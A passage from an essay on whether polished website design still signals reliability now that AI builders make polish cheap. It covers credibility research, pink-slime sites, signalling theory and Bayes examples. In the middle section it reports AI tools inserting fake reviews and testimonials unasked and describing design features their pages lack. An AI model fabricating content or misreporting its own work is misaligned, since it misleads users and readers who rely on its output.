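The evidence is weaker for some of these features than for others. Both studies support a medium type size. The evidence against using too many images is weaker, since six images did about as well as three in the first study, except in short articles. The preference for serif type appeared only in the second study, and only in combination with length. The second study is also correlational, as the researchers point out, so longer articles may have received higher ratings because of other features of the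 outlets that published them.

In the first study, the researchers took the small, medium and large values from popular news sites, so a medium page looks roughly like a mainstream news article. The students may have been responding to familiarity rather than to balance itself. That would fit with the finding by Tuch and colleagues that people quickly favour typical-looking company websites, and with a comment by one of Wobbrock's students that formats resembling traditional newspapers were more credible. If familiarity is the explanation, the numbers in the table apply to news design around 2020 and would change as news sites changed.

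### Could the students have recognised the outlets?

The students may also have succeeded with real articles because they recognised the outlets. Wobbrock and colleagues removed the outlets' names but kept their typefaces and layouts. A regular reader of the *New York Times* might recognise its headlines and spacing without seeing the name, and then rate the newspaper's reputation instead of the page. Each of the five fact-based outlets supplied 20 articles, so a student saw about ten from each and had repeated chances to recognise it. The *India Times*, probably the least familiar of the five to students in Seattle, got the lowest ratings.

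There is some evidence against this explanation. The pages in the first study didn't belong to any real outlet, and people still preferred a similar kind of page. When the researchers asked the second group of students what they had noticed, 84% of the comments were only about visual features, and the rest were about things like a word in a headline or a politician in a photo. None of the comments the researchers quote mention recognising an outlet. But people can find something familiar without knowing why, and the researchers warn that the students may not have known what they based their ratings on.

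These data cannot rule out either explanation. An experiment could settle the question by putting Breitbart articles in the *Guardian*'s layout and *Guardian* articles in Breitbart's. The study's 2,944 ratings also cover only 18 publications, and the statistical analysis allowed for differences between students but not between outlets. Another set of publications could give a different result, particularly if the questionable ones had better designers.

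### Fake newspapers and a fake bank

Fake local news sites, nicknamed "pink slime", resemble community newspapers but have no real local newsroom. Darr (2023), in *How Sticky Is Pink Slime?*, ran a survey experiment in which people saw the same headline from a fake local newspaper, a fake local website or a real television station. Participants found the fake website as credible as the real station, but the fake newspaper less credible than either. This is surprising because many of these sites have newspaper-style names. The experiment tested the effect of what a source claims to be, so it doesn't show what a newspaper-like layout adds.

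Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, led a study that showed people whole sites, both traditional news sites and algorithmically generated ones. According to Harvey's *Pink slime alert*, 46% of participants preferred the generated site. Other participants first received a tip sheet about checking bylines and looking up who runs a site. They used the advice, but 41% still preferred the generated site.

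In *What is Pink Slime?*, Gallagher (2026) tells parents that the Yale researchers found people often trust the fake sites more than the real ones. That goes further than the 46% figure supports, because the figure measures preference rather than trust, and someone might prefer a site simply because it is easier to use. Harvey notes that these sites generally don't have to run intrusive advertisements, and suggests that convenience, familiarity and agreement with readers' existing beliefs may outweigh concerns about authenticity.

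The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University heard similar comments when it asked people to use such sites for longer (Tow Center, 2022). It assigned 90 Americans a site from, or linked to, Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 outlets, without telling them the site was suspect. More than a third had a positive first impression, typically because the site looked clean and professional, had no paywall or resembled news sites they already used. One woman from Houston found her site much easier to use than most local news sites, with their adverts and paywalls.

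The good impressions often didn't last. After six days, more than two-thirds of the participants had a negative opinion of their site, and only half of those who had started out positive still were. They mostly complained about stale homepages, automated stories and missing local news, problems they often noticed only on later visits. A reader who arrives from a search engine and leaves after one article wouldn't make those visits. Most participants also didn't try to find out who owned the site until the researchers asked them to.

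This qualitative study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the design contributed. DeLuca's study included machine-generated sites, but it doesn't isolate design either, because the two kinds of site also differed in their articles and advertising. The automated stories in the Tow Center study date from 2021, when such networks filled templates with public data, so they are a poor guide to what a current language model writes. To isolate the effect of an AI-generated design, researchers would need to show people the same article on an AI-built page and on a plainer one, and vary the article's accuracy separately.

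In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Rachna Dhamija, J. D. Tygar and Marti Hearst showed 22 people 20 websites and asked which were fraudulent. Phishing sites imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. The most successful one was an exact copy of a bank's page, at an address with two v's in place of a w. It fooled about nine out of ten participants, although they knew that some sites were fake. Almost a quarter of the participants judged the sites only by the content of the page, never looking at the address bar or the browser's security indicators. One reason people gave for trusting the fake bank was its animated bear, which they thought would take a lot of effort to copy.

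Browsers have changed a great deal since 2006, so the 90% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how many people would fall for a fake site today. The bank's design also worked partly because it used a name people knew. An unfamiliar health site with a handsome layout has no such name, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many people would believe it.

### The halo effect

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for why good design might make people trust a site. One is the halo effect, in which a favourable impression of one quality leads people to think well of qualities they haven't assessed. Someone who finds a homepage attractive might assume the site is honest and easy to use.

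The 2011 experiments by Lindgaard and colleagues are the main evidence for a halo effect on websites. Participants saw each site for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to know whether it was easy to use. Yet *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* reports that their usability ratings were very stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between rounds. As the paper's title indicates, such expectations don't reliably predict how usable people will find a site once they try it. The participants had little to go on except the look of the page, so they probably used their liking for it to answer the other questions.

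The link between appeal and trust could come from a halo effect, or people may have learned that well-funded, established organisations tend to have better-looking websites and be making a rough inference from that. Both would produce the same ratings, but the inference should weaken once people learn that good design has become cheap, whereas a halo might not. These experiments can't separate the two because participants rated real homepages that differed in many ways at once.

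One result goes against both explanations. Molin showed people six fictional web pages for four seconds each and found that how appealing they considered a page affected their overall impression and whether they wanted to use the site further, but not how trustworthy they thought it was. The study used only six pages, and it could easily have missed an effect if none of them looked bad. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a link found at 50 milliseconds will hold after a few seconds.

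In a *Nature* news item that Ziya shared with a mailing list in *All it takes is 50 milliseconds*, Lindgaard also suggested that a first impression might last because people enjoy being right. She said they keep using a site that made a good first impression to prove to themselves that they chose well. This may be true of some readers, but the Tow Center participants readily changed their minds when a good-looking site turned out to have nothing new on it.

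### Processing fluency

The other explanation is processing fluency, which is how easily a person takes in and understands something. According to this theory, people notice that a statement was easy to process but not why, and mistake the ease for a sign that it is familiar or true. Clear type on a plain background would then make a false claim a little more believable.

Direct evidence for this comes from outside web design. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true at about chance level. The statements were short and obscure, so people had little else to base an answer on.

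Psychologists have also found in many experiments that people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before. Researchers often explain this by fluency too, because a repeated statement is easier to process. A page's design can make its claims easier to process without repeating them, but this visual ease may not have the same effect as ease from repetition. *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) found that visual ease influenced judgments of beauty more than judgments of truth.

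The web experiments fit that distinction fairly well. Simple, typical pages are presumably easier to take in, and Tuch and colleagues found that people considered them more beautiful. The evidence for an effect on belief is weaker. In the first study by Wobbrock and colleagues, text in small type was as believable as text in medium type, and text in large type was less believable, which is hard to explain if text seems truer when it is easier to read. Harris and colleagues changed women's impression of a health site without changing their beliefs about alcohol and cancer, although they didn't vary how readable the text was.

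Fluency may help explain why people like a page and keep reading it, but there is only weak evidence that a readable layout makes them believe a website's false claims. The halo effect has better support as an explanation of credibility ratings, mainly because researchers have measured appeal and trust on the same pages. Researchers have not properly tested either theory with false health advice on a page that readers had time to study.

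### What can outweigh design

In most of these experiments, people could judge only the design, whereas on a real site they also have a name, a text and their own opinions. Pariera (2012), in *Information Literacy on the Web*, had 70 college students judge health websites with good and bad designs. One group saw sites that were otherwise credible, and the other saw sites that were not. Good design made the credible sites seem more credible, but it didn't make up for the weaknesses of the others. This agrees with the staged model from the menopause research, in which design helps a site pass a first look and content matters more afterwards. Design may therefore help most when the text also looks credible, as fluent text with plausible references usually does.

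Besides design, a known name is probably the strongest influence on trust. Robins and colleagues found that health sites with well-known brands scored highly for both design and credibility. Kelly notes that the link with brands was not statistically significant, and because the participants could see the names while they rated the designs, some may have liked a page better because they trusted its owner. The health experts in the Stanford research all ranked the National Institutes of Health first, which is a clearer case of reputation deciding credibility, though nobody has tested them with an ugly version of the same page.

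Prior belief can also work against a good design. Harris and colleagues cite research in which people examined unwelcome health advice more critically and then rejected it, and a study in which people struggling to change their drinking looked for pro-drinking material online. In their own study, the women who drank more heavily felt more at risk than the others and had stronger intentions to cut down, although the researchers had expected that they might be the most defensive about the site. Feeling at risk didn't make these women dismiss the message, whichever version of the site they saw, so people don't always reject evidence that conflicts with their habits.

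The effect of expertise is less clear. Experts in the Stanford research rarely mentioned design, but no one varied the design to test whether it influenced them anyway. Knowing a subject does give readers something to check a page against. Some of the Tow Center participants became suspicious at first sight because their site's name referred to the area in a way that local people wouldn't. Having lived there was enough for them to notice this without media literacy training, but a reader from another state could have seen nothing wrong with the same well-designed page.

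## How AI tools produce a finished-looking site with unchecked content

In many of the experiments, researchers changed a page's design but kept its text the same. An AI site builder generates both the text and the design from one request, even when the request contains hardly any facts.

Suppose a well-meaning volunteer at a town's history society asks an AI tool for a website about the local railway station. She types the station's name, mentions that it closed in the 1960s, and asks for a timeline, some old photographs and a page about the society.

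### From request to published page

The builder begins with the structure. For example, Wix Harmony, an editor announced in January 2026, has an AI agent called Aria that can make changes ranging from a new colour palette to a full page redesign, according to PetaPixel's *Wix Harmony Lets You Build a Website Using Natural Language Prompts* (2026). CMSWire's *Wix Launches Wix Harmony* explains that users can also generate a single section and adjust it by hand.

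The volunteer might get a large opening picture, a row of three statistics, a timeline, a gallery, some visitors' memories and an "about" page. This layout makes no factual claims, but it has spaces that must be filled with facts. The row of statistics, for example, needs three numbers, and she hasn't supplied any.

The model then writes the text, using web searches or what it learned in training, and for a small station neither may offer much. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that builds a web page in answer to a question, and includes the instructions from an early prototype. These required the model to search for facts about any named place, called made-up information "a critical failure", and banned placeholders and simulated data. Google's researchers probably put these rules in capital letters because the model did not reliably behave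 that way without them. The paper reports which pages people preferred and how often the pages had technical errors, but not how many of the pages' claims were true.

Generated pictures are a problem for local history. In the same instructions, the researchers let the model generate images of general subjects and world-famous landmarks, but told it to search for real photographs of lesser-known places. A generated picture of a steam train at a small-town platform appears to show what the station looked like, but the roof, the number of tracks and everything else could be wrong. In a chart, the model may invent the passenger numbers or draw real ones incorrectly. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a November test of AI design agents, lists mismatches between data and visuals among the agents' recurring failures.

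That leaves the "about" page, the visitors' memories and the references. *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT added deceptive elements to websites without being asked, including fake reviews and testimonials. According to Fast Company Middle East, only one response in the study advised caution, about a pre-ticked newsletter box. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave broadly similar results. All of these models are now old, but heise online's *Generated online stores* describes a later German study in which AI models still put false reviews and price comparisons into online shops. Shoppers expect reviews, so AI tools may be less likely to add them to a history site.

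The volunteer could check most of what the builder gives her:

| Part of the site | What it claims | What she could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, menus, colours, type | Nothing about the station | Nothing to check |
| Timeline and main text | Dates, names, causes | Old newspapers, railway records |
| Photographs | How the place looked | The society's own collection |
| Charts | Passenger numbers | The original figures |
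| "About" page | Who runs the society and since when | Her colleagues, the minutes |
| Visitors' memories | That real people said these things | The people themselves |
| References | That the sources exist and support the text | The sources |

Nothing in the process makes her do so, and she can publish the site as soon as she likes the look of it. Some developers have their tools check with the user first. The instructions for Claude Design, a design tool from the AI company Anthropic, tell the model to ask before it adds sections or text, as quoted in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*. That would at least alert the volunteer that the software had proposed the visitors' memories. But she might approve the section because it suits the page, without asking where the memories came from.

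### Why the author may think the work is done

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) gives some evidence that people check less when an AI model produces a finished product for them. The company analysed 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced something like an app, a document or code. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

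These differences are small, and Anthropic offers other explanations besides the finished look. Accuracy may matter less in such tasks, or people may have checked the content outside the conversation, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Accuracy does matter for the station website, which contains thirty dates. But building it feels like a design task, so the volunteer may spend an hour on the shade of green and forget about the dates.

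The software's explanations can add to the false confidence. As they work, many tools generate descriptions of their design decisions, such as accessible colours or tabs that work from a keyboard. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools on 24 tasks each and compared every specific claim in these descriptions with the resulting page. About a quarter of the claims were not fully met, rising to 34% on tasks mainly about how a page should behave. Claude scored highest, at 0.87 out of 1, and Google's Firebase Studio lowest, at 0.53.

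The researchers suggest that such explanations make a page seem more complete to people who can't judge it for themselves. However, they measured mismatches between the explanations and the pages, not what users believed, and the mismatches concerned design rather than facts. Still, if a tool doesn't reliably include the tabs it has just described, its note that the timeline "draws on local archives" is also weak evidence of where the content came from.

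Krauß and colleagues report that participants in their ChatGPT study were mostly satisfied with the ready-to-use pages they had made, or surprised at how well ChatGPT had done. Only four mentioned possible problems such as fake customer reviews, and only when the researchers asked them directly about social implications.

### Cost and time

Google's researchers hired 18 freelancers through Upwork to make sites they could compare with their AI system's pages. Each freelance site cost between $100 and $130 and took about three to five hours, while the AI system took a minute or two. The freelancers had detailed guidelines but got no answers to follow-up questions, and they were allowed to use AI, so these figures are probably near the low end for professional work.

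The volunteer could pay much less. Lovable, a popular AI builder, lists its Pro plan at $25 a month and its Business plan at $50, each with 100 credits. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives the same starting prices in a late-2026 profile. Rapidevelopers' *Lovable pricing and credits explained* also lists a free plan with five credits a day. Since August 2026, the same credits have covered building a site, running it and any AI features it uses. Replit, a competitor, has a free plan that allows one published app and a Pro plan that costs $100 a month. A month of Lovable Pro costs about a fifth to a quarter of what Google paid for one freelance site.

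AI tools save less design work when compared with older templates, which already let people without design skills assemble a decent page from ready-made parts. But templates usually came with filler text, so the volunteer would have had to write the station's history herself, and readers would have seen that the page was unfinished if she forgot to replace any of the scrambled Latin. An AI draft has no filler text to remind her that she still has work to do.

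AI has reduced the time it takes to check a site's facts much less than the time it takes to build the site. Suppose the station website makes 40 factual claims and each takes five minutes to look up. Checking them all would take over three hours, about as long as one of Google's freelancers needed to build a whole site, and some claims about a small station could take an afternoon in an archive. Checking used to be a modest addition to a long job, but with AI builders it can be nearly the whole job, which makes it more tempting to skip.

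### How well the tools design

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, August 2025) compared ten AI tools on visual quality. Each tool received 30 briefs, for sites such as shops, blogs and local businesses, which produced 300 sites in total. A panel of 194 designers, developers and researchers saw pairs of sites made from the same brief, without knowing which tools had made them, and answered one question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?"

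After 4,075 comparisons, a tool called Orchids ranked first, winning 67.5% of its matches. Figma Make won 57.1% and Lovable 54.8%, while Replit came last with 38.9%. The researchers describe Orchids as substantially ahead of the rest, but its 95% interval overlaps with those of all but the bottom two tools, so the order in the middle of the table means little. Figma Make also received shortened briefs because of a limit on request length. Most importantly, the researchers included no human-made sites, so a win shows only that a site looked better than another AI-made one.

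Leviathan and colleagues at Google compared pages generated by a system running on Gemini 3 with sites made by freelancers. On prompts taken from LMArena, a site where people compare AI models, raters preferred the freelancer's site in 50.0% of comparisons and the AI page in 35.3%, with no preference in the rest. On a second set of prompts, which asked for information on topics like the history of tea, they preferred the freelancer's site by 55.5% to 30.0%. On the same set, they preferred the AI page to Google's top search result by 73.5% to 19.0%. Raters only chose the result they liked better, so an AI page with several wrong dates could still have beaten a dull but accurate one. The researchers were also testing their own company's product.

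The models have improved since then. Huang and colleagues gave 11 models 84 design jobs in Figma, a program that many professional designers use, and had designers compare the results without knowing which model made each one. Claude Opus 5.5 won 78.0% of its comparisons, GPT-6 Astra won 68.3%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash won 14.4%. The models differed most in layout, particularly on crowded screens such as dashboards and product pages. This test didn't include human designs either, and it covered designs for apps and other interfaces rather than published websites. The researchers supplied the content, which left little need to invent any.

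*WebViSE* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on whole websites. On one benchmark, all seven scored between 91 and 96 out of 100 for appearance and between 92 and 98 for functionality. On another, which uses software to click through a site and check whether its features work, they scored only 46% to 58%. The two benchmarks evidently have very different standards for a working site, so comparing appearance scores from the first with functionality scores from the second doesn't show that the sites look far better than they work. None of these scores measures whether the text is accurate.

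AI designs do less well on originality. *Usable but Conventional* (May 2026) compared AI-made and human-made prototypes and found that the AI ones tended to follow familiar patterns and that people enjoyed them less. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared posters and other images from six AI models with award-winning work, and all six models scored lower on originality. However, an AI model did the judging, and the study didn't cover websites.

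### The default style

Anthropic's design guidance describes well how AI-built pages look when nobody asks for a particular style. Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, an add-on for Claude, steers the model away from generic system fonts, predictable purple gradients and "cookie-cutter components". Levix's *通过 Claude Skills 提升前端设计质量*, published in a Chinese newsletter, reproduces a longer version that names Inter, Roboto and Arial as overused typefaces and singles out purple gradients on white backgrounds. The list for Claude Design adds boxes with rounded corners and a coloured stripe down the left side.

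To measure how similar AI-generated pages are, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, had GPT-5.5 make ten pages from each of 100 prompts. They then calculated a Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct designs in a set. Ten identical pages would score 1 and ten completely different ones would score 10. The average, based on screenshots, was about 2.4. Imteyaz and colleagues found that pages from the five tools they studied also converged in general appearance and layout, though less in colour. They didn't measure human-made pages in the same way, so it is hard to tell how unusual this is.

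Models produce similar designs partly because most requests leave most decisions open. The volunteer didn't mention a typeface, so the model had to pick one, and it tends to pick the same one each time. In *frontend-aesthetics*, bejranonda summarises Anthropic's explanation that safe choices dominate the web pages models learn from, so models are most likely to produce them. Triaridis and colleagues add that later training, which rewards models for answers that score well, can narrow the range of outputs further. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) also blame the push to make generation effortless, because an author who never has to stop and choose usually ends up with the default.

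Websites were becoming more alike before AI tools began building them. Imteyaz and colleagues cite research that found this trend after 2007 and attributed it largely to developers adopting shared frameworks such as Bootstrap. The default style is close to the simple, typical look that made the best first impression in experiments by Tuch and colleagues, so looking conventional is not a disadvantage with readers, though a designer may find it tedious.

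Specific instructions can easily change a site's style. Google's researchers replaced a short passage about style in their instructions with a more detailed one, and the colours, fonts, icons and generated pictures changed to match. General advice does much less. In one example from Sun, Zhao and colleagues, a popular set of design tips changed Claude Opus 5's World Cup page little, while instructions based on particular techniques from existing websites changed it noticeably. Triaridis and colleagues got similar results by giving GPT-5.5 a list of specific design features for each page, which raised its score from about 2.4 to 4.1.

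Banning the clichés can produce new ones. Anthropic warns Claude in its guidance that it still tends to settle on common choices, such as the typeface Space Grotesk, even when trying to be original. The Claude Design list also includes Fraunces, a more decorative typeface missing from the earlier list. Another version of the guidance, copied in Smithery's *frontend design*, tells the model to act as the head of a design studio whose client has already rejected anything that felt templated. Anthropic's *Elevate Claude's design using skills* says consistently good results often take detailed instructions and several rounds of changes, though it was written for an older model, Sonnet 4.5.

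### Can people recognise an AI-built page?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people can tell AI-built websites from human-built ones. The closest is probably *The Perfection Paradox* (2026), in which 16 experts tried to identify an AI-made design for an API, the set of rules programs use to communicate with each other. Only three got it right, which is significantly worse than guessing. Those who got it wrong often took the design's consistency and thoroughness as signs of an experienced human. One engineer thought the attention to detail suggested "someone determined not to repeat mistakes". The few who were right noticed the same quality but found it suspicious, calling the design "too elegant".

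Sixteen people is a small sample, and an API specification has no colours or photographs that could reveal it as AI-generated. However, studies of other material point in the same direction. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites earlier tests with text, images and audio in which people identified AI-generated content only slightly better than chance. The paper also suggests that people may overestimate their ability because they remember the fakes they caught and never find out about the ones they missed.

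Someone who knows the common signs of AI design, such as purple gradients, could probably spot many default pages. They would also mistake some human designers' work for AI output, since models learned these patterns from human-made sites, and they would miss any page whose author had asked for a different style. If the volunteer requests a cream paper background, dark green headings and an old-fashioned railway typeface, her site will lose most of the usual signs of AI, but the dates in the timeline will be no more accurate.

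## How much evidence a polished look gives

An AI builder can make the station website look good whether or not its dates are right. A polished look could still be useful evidence if unreliable sites have one less often than reliable sites do. Whether they do, and for how long, depends on which publishers find polish worth paying for.

### Why some features are informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. Education is a potential signal because people can choose to get more of it, though doing so takes money, time and effort. It becomes an actual signal only if getting it is less of a burden for productive people than for unproductive ones. If the burden were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers couldn't tell them apart.

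Spence's example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get the education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, which means *y\** is above 1. The more productive workers will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, which means *y\** is below 2. So if the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers reach it, and the employer is right to pay them more. The education in this example doesn't make anyone better at the job, and it is informative only because reaching the threshold costs the less productive workers more than the extra pay.

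Web designers generally charge honest and dishonest customers the same price, so Spence's condition about costs doesn't obviously apply to web design. But publishers can also differ in how much they gain from a polished look. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns a site an extra $100 a month. A clinic that plans to keep its site for five years would gain $6,000, while someone who plans to abandon a site after three months would gain $300. If polish costs $3,000, only the clinic will buy it. If it costs $25, both will, and readers can no longer use polish to tell the two sites apart.

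Even at $3,000, polish would show only that a publisher had money and expected to stay in business, which might also be true of a company selling useless supplements. *Signals in Social Supernets* (Donath, 2007) explains this with a point from the biologist Amotz Zahavi, that a costly signal is reliable evidence only of the resource spent on it. An expensive car is good evidence that its owner is rich but poor evidence that they are attractive. Similarly, an expensive website was evidence of accuracy only to the extent that publishers with money and long-term plans also checked their facts.

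### Hard-to-fake signals and conventions

Donath distinguishes between assessment signals, which people can produce only if they have the quality being signaled, and conventional signals, which depend on custom. Lifting a 500-pound weight is an assessment signal of strength. An age on an online profile is a conventional signal, because it is as easy to type 24 as 62. Conventional signals can still work if society punishes people who misuse them. Anyone can buy a siren for their car, but the law discourages it. Publishers face no such punishment for having a website that looks better than their research.

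The distinction is a matter of degree, since people can fake almost any signal if they want to badly enough. As a sign of accuracy, polish was always closer to a convention, but a custom-made website used to be fairly good evidence that its owner had design skills or could afford to hire a designer. Now that AI can build websites, readers can't infer even that from a polished look.

Heuer and Glassman apply Donath's distinction to news in *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024). They watched 20 American journalists and 23 members of a German state parliament, who stood in for ordinary readers, judge live news sites. Design was a criterion for 52% of the politicians and 30% of the journalists. One politician said that fringe sites used to look like "bad PowerPoint presentations" but that many now look more professional.

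Heuer and Glassman consider design easy to manipulate because of website builders and templates, and they recommend leaving it out of advice to readers. They consider authors, sources and reputation harder to manipulate, though a fake list of sources is now easy to produce and can go unnoticed if the reader doesn't look them up. They based these judgments on imagining how an unreliable publisher might cheat, and they invite others to test them. Most participants in both groups correctly identified the unreliable sites, so paying attention to design doesn't seem to have harmed them much.

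### An example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader thinks an unfamiliar health site is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that 80% of reliable sites look polished, compared with 30% of unreliable ones. All the percentages in this example are invented.

Out of 100 reliable and 100 unreliable sites, 80 reliable ones and 30 unreliable ones would look polished. A polished site would therefore be reliable in 80 cases out of 110, or 73%. The same calculation in odds is:

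prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1 × (80% ÷ 30%) ≈ 2.67, or 2.67 to 1

Now suppose AI builders raise the share of sites that look polished to 90% among reliable sites and 80% among unreliable ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.125, and a polished site is reliable only 53% of the time, so polish should hardly change the reader's estimate of whether a site is reliable.

A growing number of unreliable sites is a separate problem. If a reader comes across three unreliable sites for every reliable one, the probability that a given site is reliable is 25% before considering its design. A polished look raises that only to 27%.

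| Share polished (reliable / unreliable) | Prior odds | Reliable if polished | Reliable if poor-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 30% | 1 to 1 | 73% | 22% |
| 90% / 80% | 1 to 1 | 53% | 33% |
| 80% / 30% | 1 to 3 | 47% | 9% |
| 90% / 80% | 1 to 3 | 27% | 14% |

With these numbers, the extra unreliable sites lower the 73% slightly more than the weaker signal does. They would bring it down to 47% even if polish had stayed as informative as before. A rise in AI-built sites lowers the prior odds only if a larger share of the sites readers come across is then unreliable, and that share also depends on what search engines and social media show them.

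Readers can also go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose polish, fluent text and a tidy list of references each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they were independent, their combined ratio would be about 3.4. But if unreliable publishers get all three from the same tool, a reader who has noticed the polish learns little more from the text and references, and the combined ratio stays close to 1.5.

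### What a poor look is worth

If half of all sites are reliable, 22% of poor-looking sites are reliable in the original example, and 33% are once AI builders are common. A poor look is now weaker evidence against a site, but it still lowers the probability that the site is reliable by 17 percentage points, whereas polish raises it by only three. The effects differ this much because poor-looking sites have become rare, falling from 90 of the 200 sites to 30.

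This is unfair to honest authors without design skills. Someone who publishes accurate advice in a clumsy layout will look suspicious either way. They could use an AI builder to raise a reasonable reader's estimate from 33% to 53% without changing a word of the advice. If every author did this, polish would resemble the requirements that Spence calls "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". He showed that people may keep putting money or effort into a signal that distinguishes nobody, because anyone who stopped would look worse.

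A poor look could become a sign of reliability. Suppose 95% of unreliable sites looked polished, because bulk publishers all used AI builders, but only 90% of reliable ones did, because some careful amateurs still made their own pages. If there were equal numbers of reliable and unreliable sites, 10 out of every 15 poor-looking sites, or 67%, would be reliable. This probably wouldn't last, since an AI builder can make an amateurish page as easily as a polished one.

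### Had templates already made polish cheap?

Website templates existed long before AI builders, so polish may have stopped being a useful signal years ago. *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* found that the average difference between websites' layouts fell by more than 30% as shared software libraries spread. The drop happened between 2010 and 2016, according to The Conversation's *Yes, websites really are starting to look more similar*. Freelancers were also cheap. Google paid $100 to $130 for each of its comparison sites, and at that price even the publisher who planned to leave after three months would have profited from polish.

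But unreliable publishers didn't necessarily use cheap templates well. The students in the Wobbrock experiment still rated articles from fact-based outlets as more believable on average, when they could see little more than the articles' appearance. Abdali, Gurav and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Misinformation from Website Screenshots*, found an even larger difference using software. They collected 50,000 screenshots of articles from more than 500 news domains in 2017, half from real news sites and half from sites that a browser extension listed as fake, biased, satirical or otherwise unreliable. They gave the software the correct labels for 5% of the screenshots. It classified as real about 86% of the screenshots from real news sites and about 16% of those from the other sites. Taken at face value, that is a likelihood ratio of about 5.5.

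We can't use this ratio for polish, because the software may have recognised individual sites. Each domain had about 100 screenshots, so the labelled ones probably included several from most domains. The software did even better when Abdali and colleagues used the pages' HTML tags instead of screenshots, and they explain that articles from the same domain share these tags. A fairer test would use sites that weren't in the training data.

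The objection is still partly right. Much of the decline in the value of polish may have come before AI builders, so the fall from 73% to 53% in the example isn't an estimate of AI's effect. The main difference between AI builders and templates is that AI builders also write the text.

### Effort and small publishers

A polished page might still show that its author made an effort, though perhaps only a small one. If most AI-built pages share a default style, an unusual design suggests that somebody wasn't satisfied with the first result, but a few specific instructions can produce one. Even an author who spends days on typography may not have checked any facts. Design is better evidence of careful content where the two overlap, as in a diagram of how to treat an injury, but a reader would need to know something about the injury to recognise a good diagram.

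Cheap design does help reliable small publishers, such as a local charity that can't afford a designer. The Bayes example allows for this by raising the share of reliable sites that look polished from 80% to 90%. But suppose readers accept every polished site and reject every poor-looking one. In the original example, with 100 reliable and 100 unreliable sites, they would wrongly reject 20 reliable sites and accept 30 unreliable ones. With cheap design, they would wrongly reject 10 reliable sites and accept 80 unreliable ones. Readers can welcome cheap design for the charity's sake without treating polish as evidence. If they judged sites in other ways, the charity could still benefit from having a clear, usable page.

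### A measured case: job applications

No one has tracked how the value of web design as a signal has changed over time, but *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) does something similar for job applications. It covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 on Freelancer.com, a site for hiring freelancers for short jobs. Each application included a price and a short written proposal.

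Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each was tailored to the job. They estimated a worker's effort from the time between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, workers who spent longer tended to write better-tailored proposals, and workers whose proposals scored higher were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired. Employers seemed to know this, since raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $25.67.

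In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals with AI. In the final months of the study, proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took more time scored lower. Across all applications, the score no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job with five stars, and its value to employers had fallen to $14.85. Effort still predicted success, but employers could no longer judge it from the proposal.

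The proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences were no longer useful to employers. AI-built websites could likewise look quite different from one another without their design showing which ones are reliable.

Employers still gave some weight to tailoring after it had stopped predicting results, perhaps because they hadn't fully adjusted. Yet they found out whether the work got done, and in Spence's model this kind of feedback corrects an employer's mistaken beliefs. Readers might take much longer to stop trusting polish, because someone who follows bad advice about food and blood pressure may never discover that it was wrong.

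Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals gave no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are estimates from a model based on pre-ChatGPT data, not observed changes.

The study is good evidence that AI can make a signal less informative by making it easy to produce, but the signal was tailoring, not polish. The closest equivalents to polish in a proposal are clear English and a professional tone. The researchers scored these in a group with relevant skills and experience, and employers placed no statistically significant value on that group even before ChatGPT. Polish may therefore have mattered little to employers in the first place. The market was also changing in other ways, as the average number of applications per job more than doubled. But AI is the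 most likely explanation for the decline in tailoring's effect on hiring, which began after ChatGPT appeared and continued after the platform introduced its own tool.

Galdin and Silbert suggest that AI weakens signals when people write to persuade, but can improve communication when they write to inform. Web pages often do both. For someone on a blood-pressure drug, a clear table of foods to avoid makes correct advice easier to follow, but it could also make wrong advice more convincing.

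### What nobody has measured

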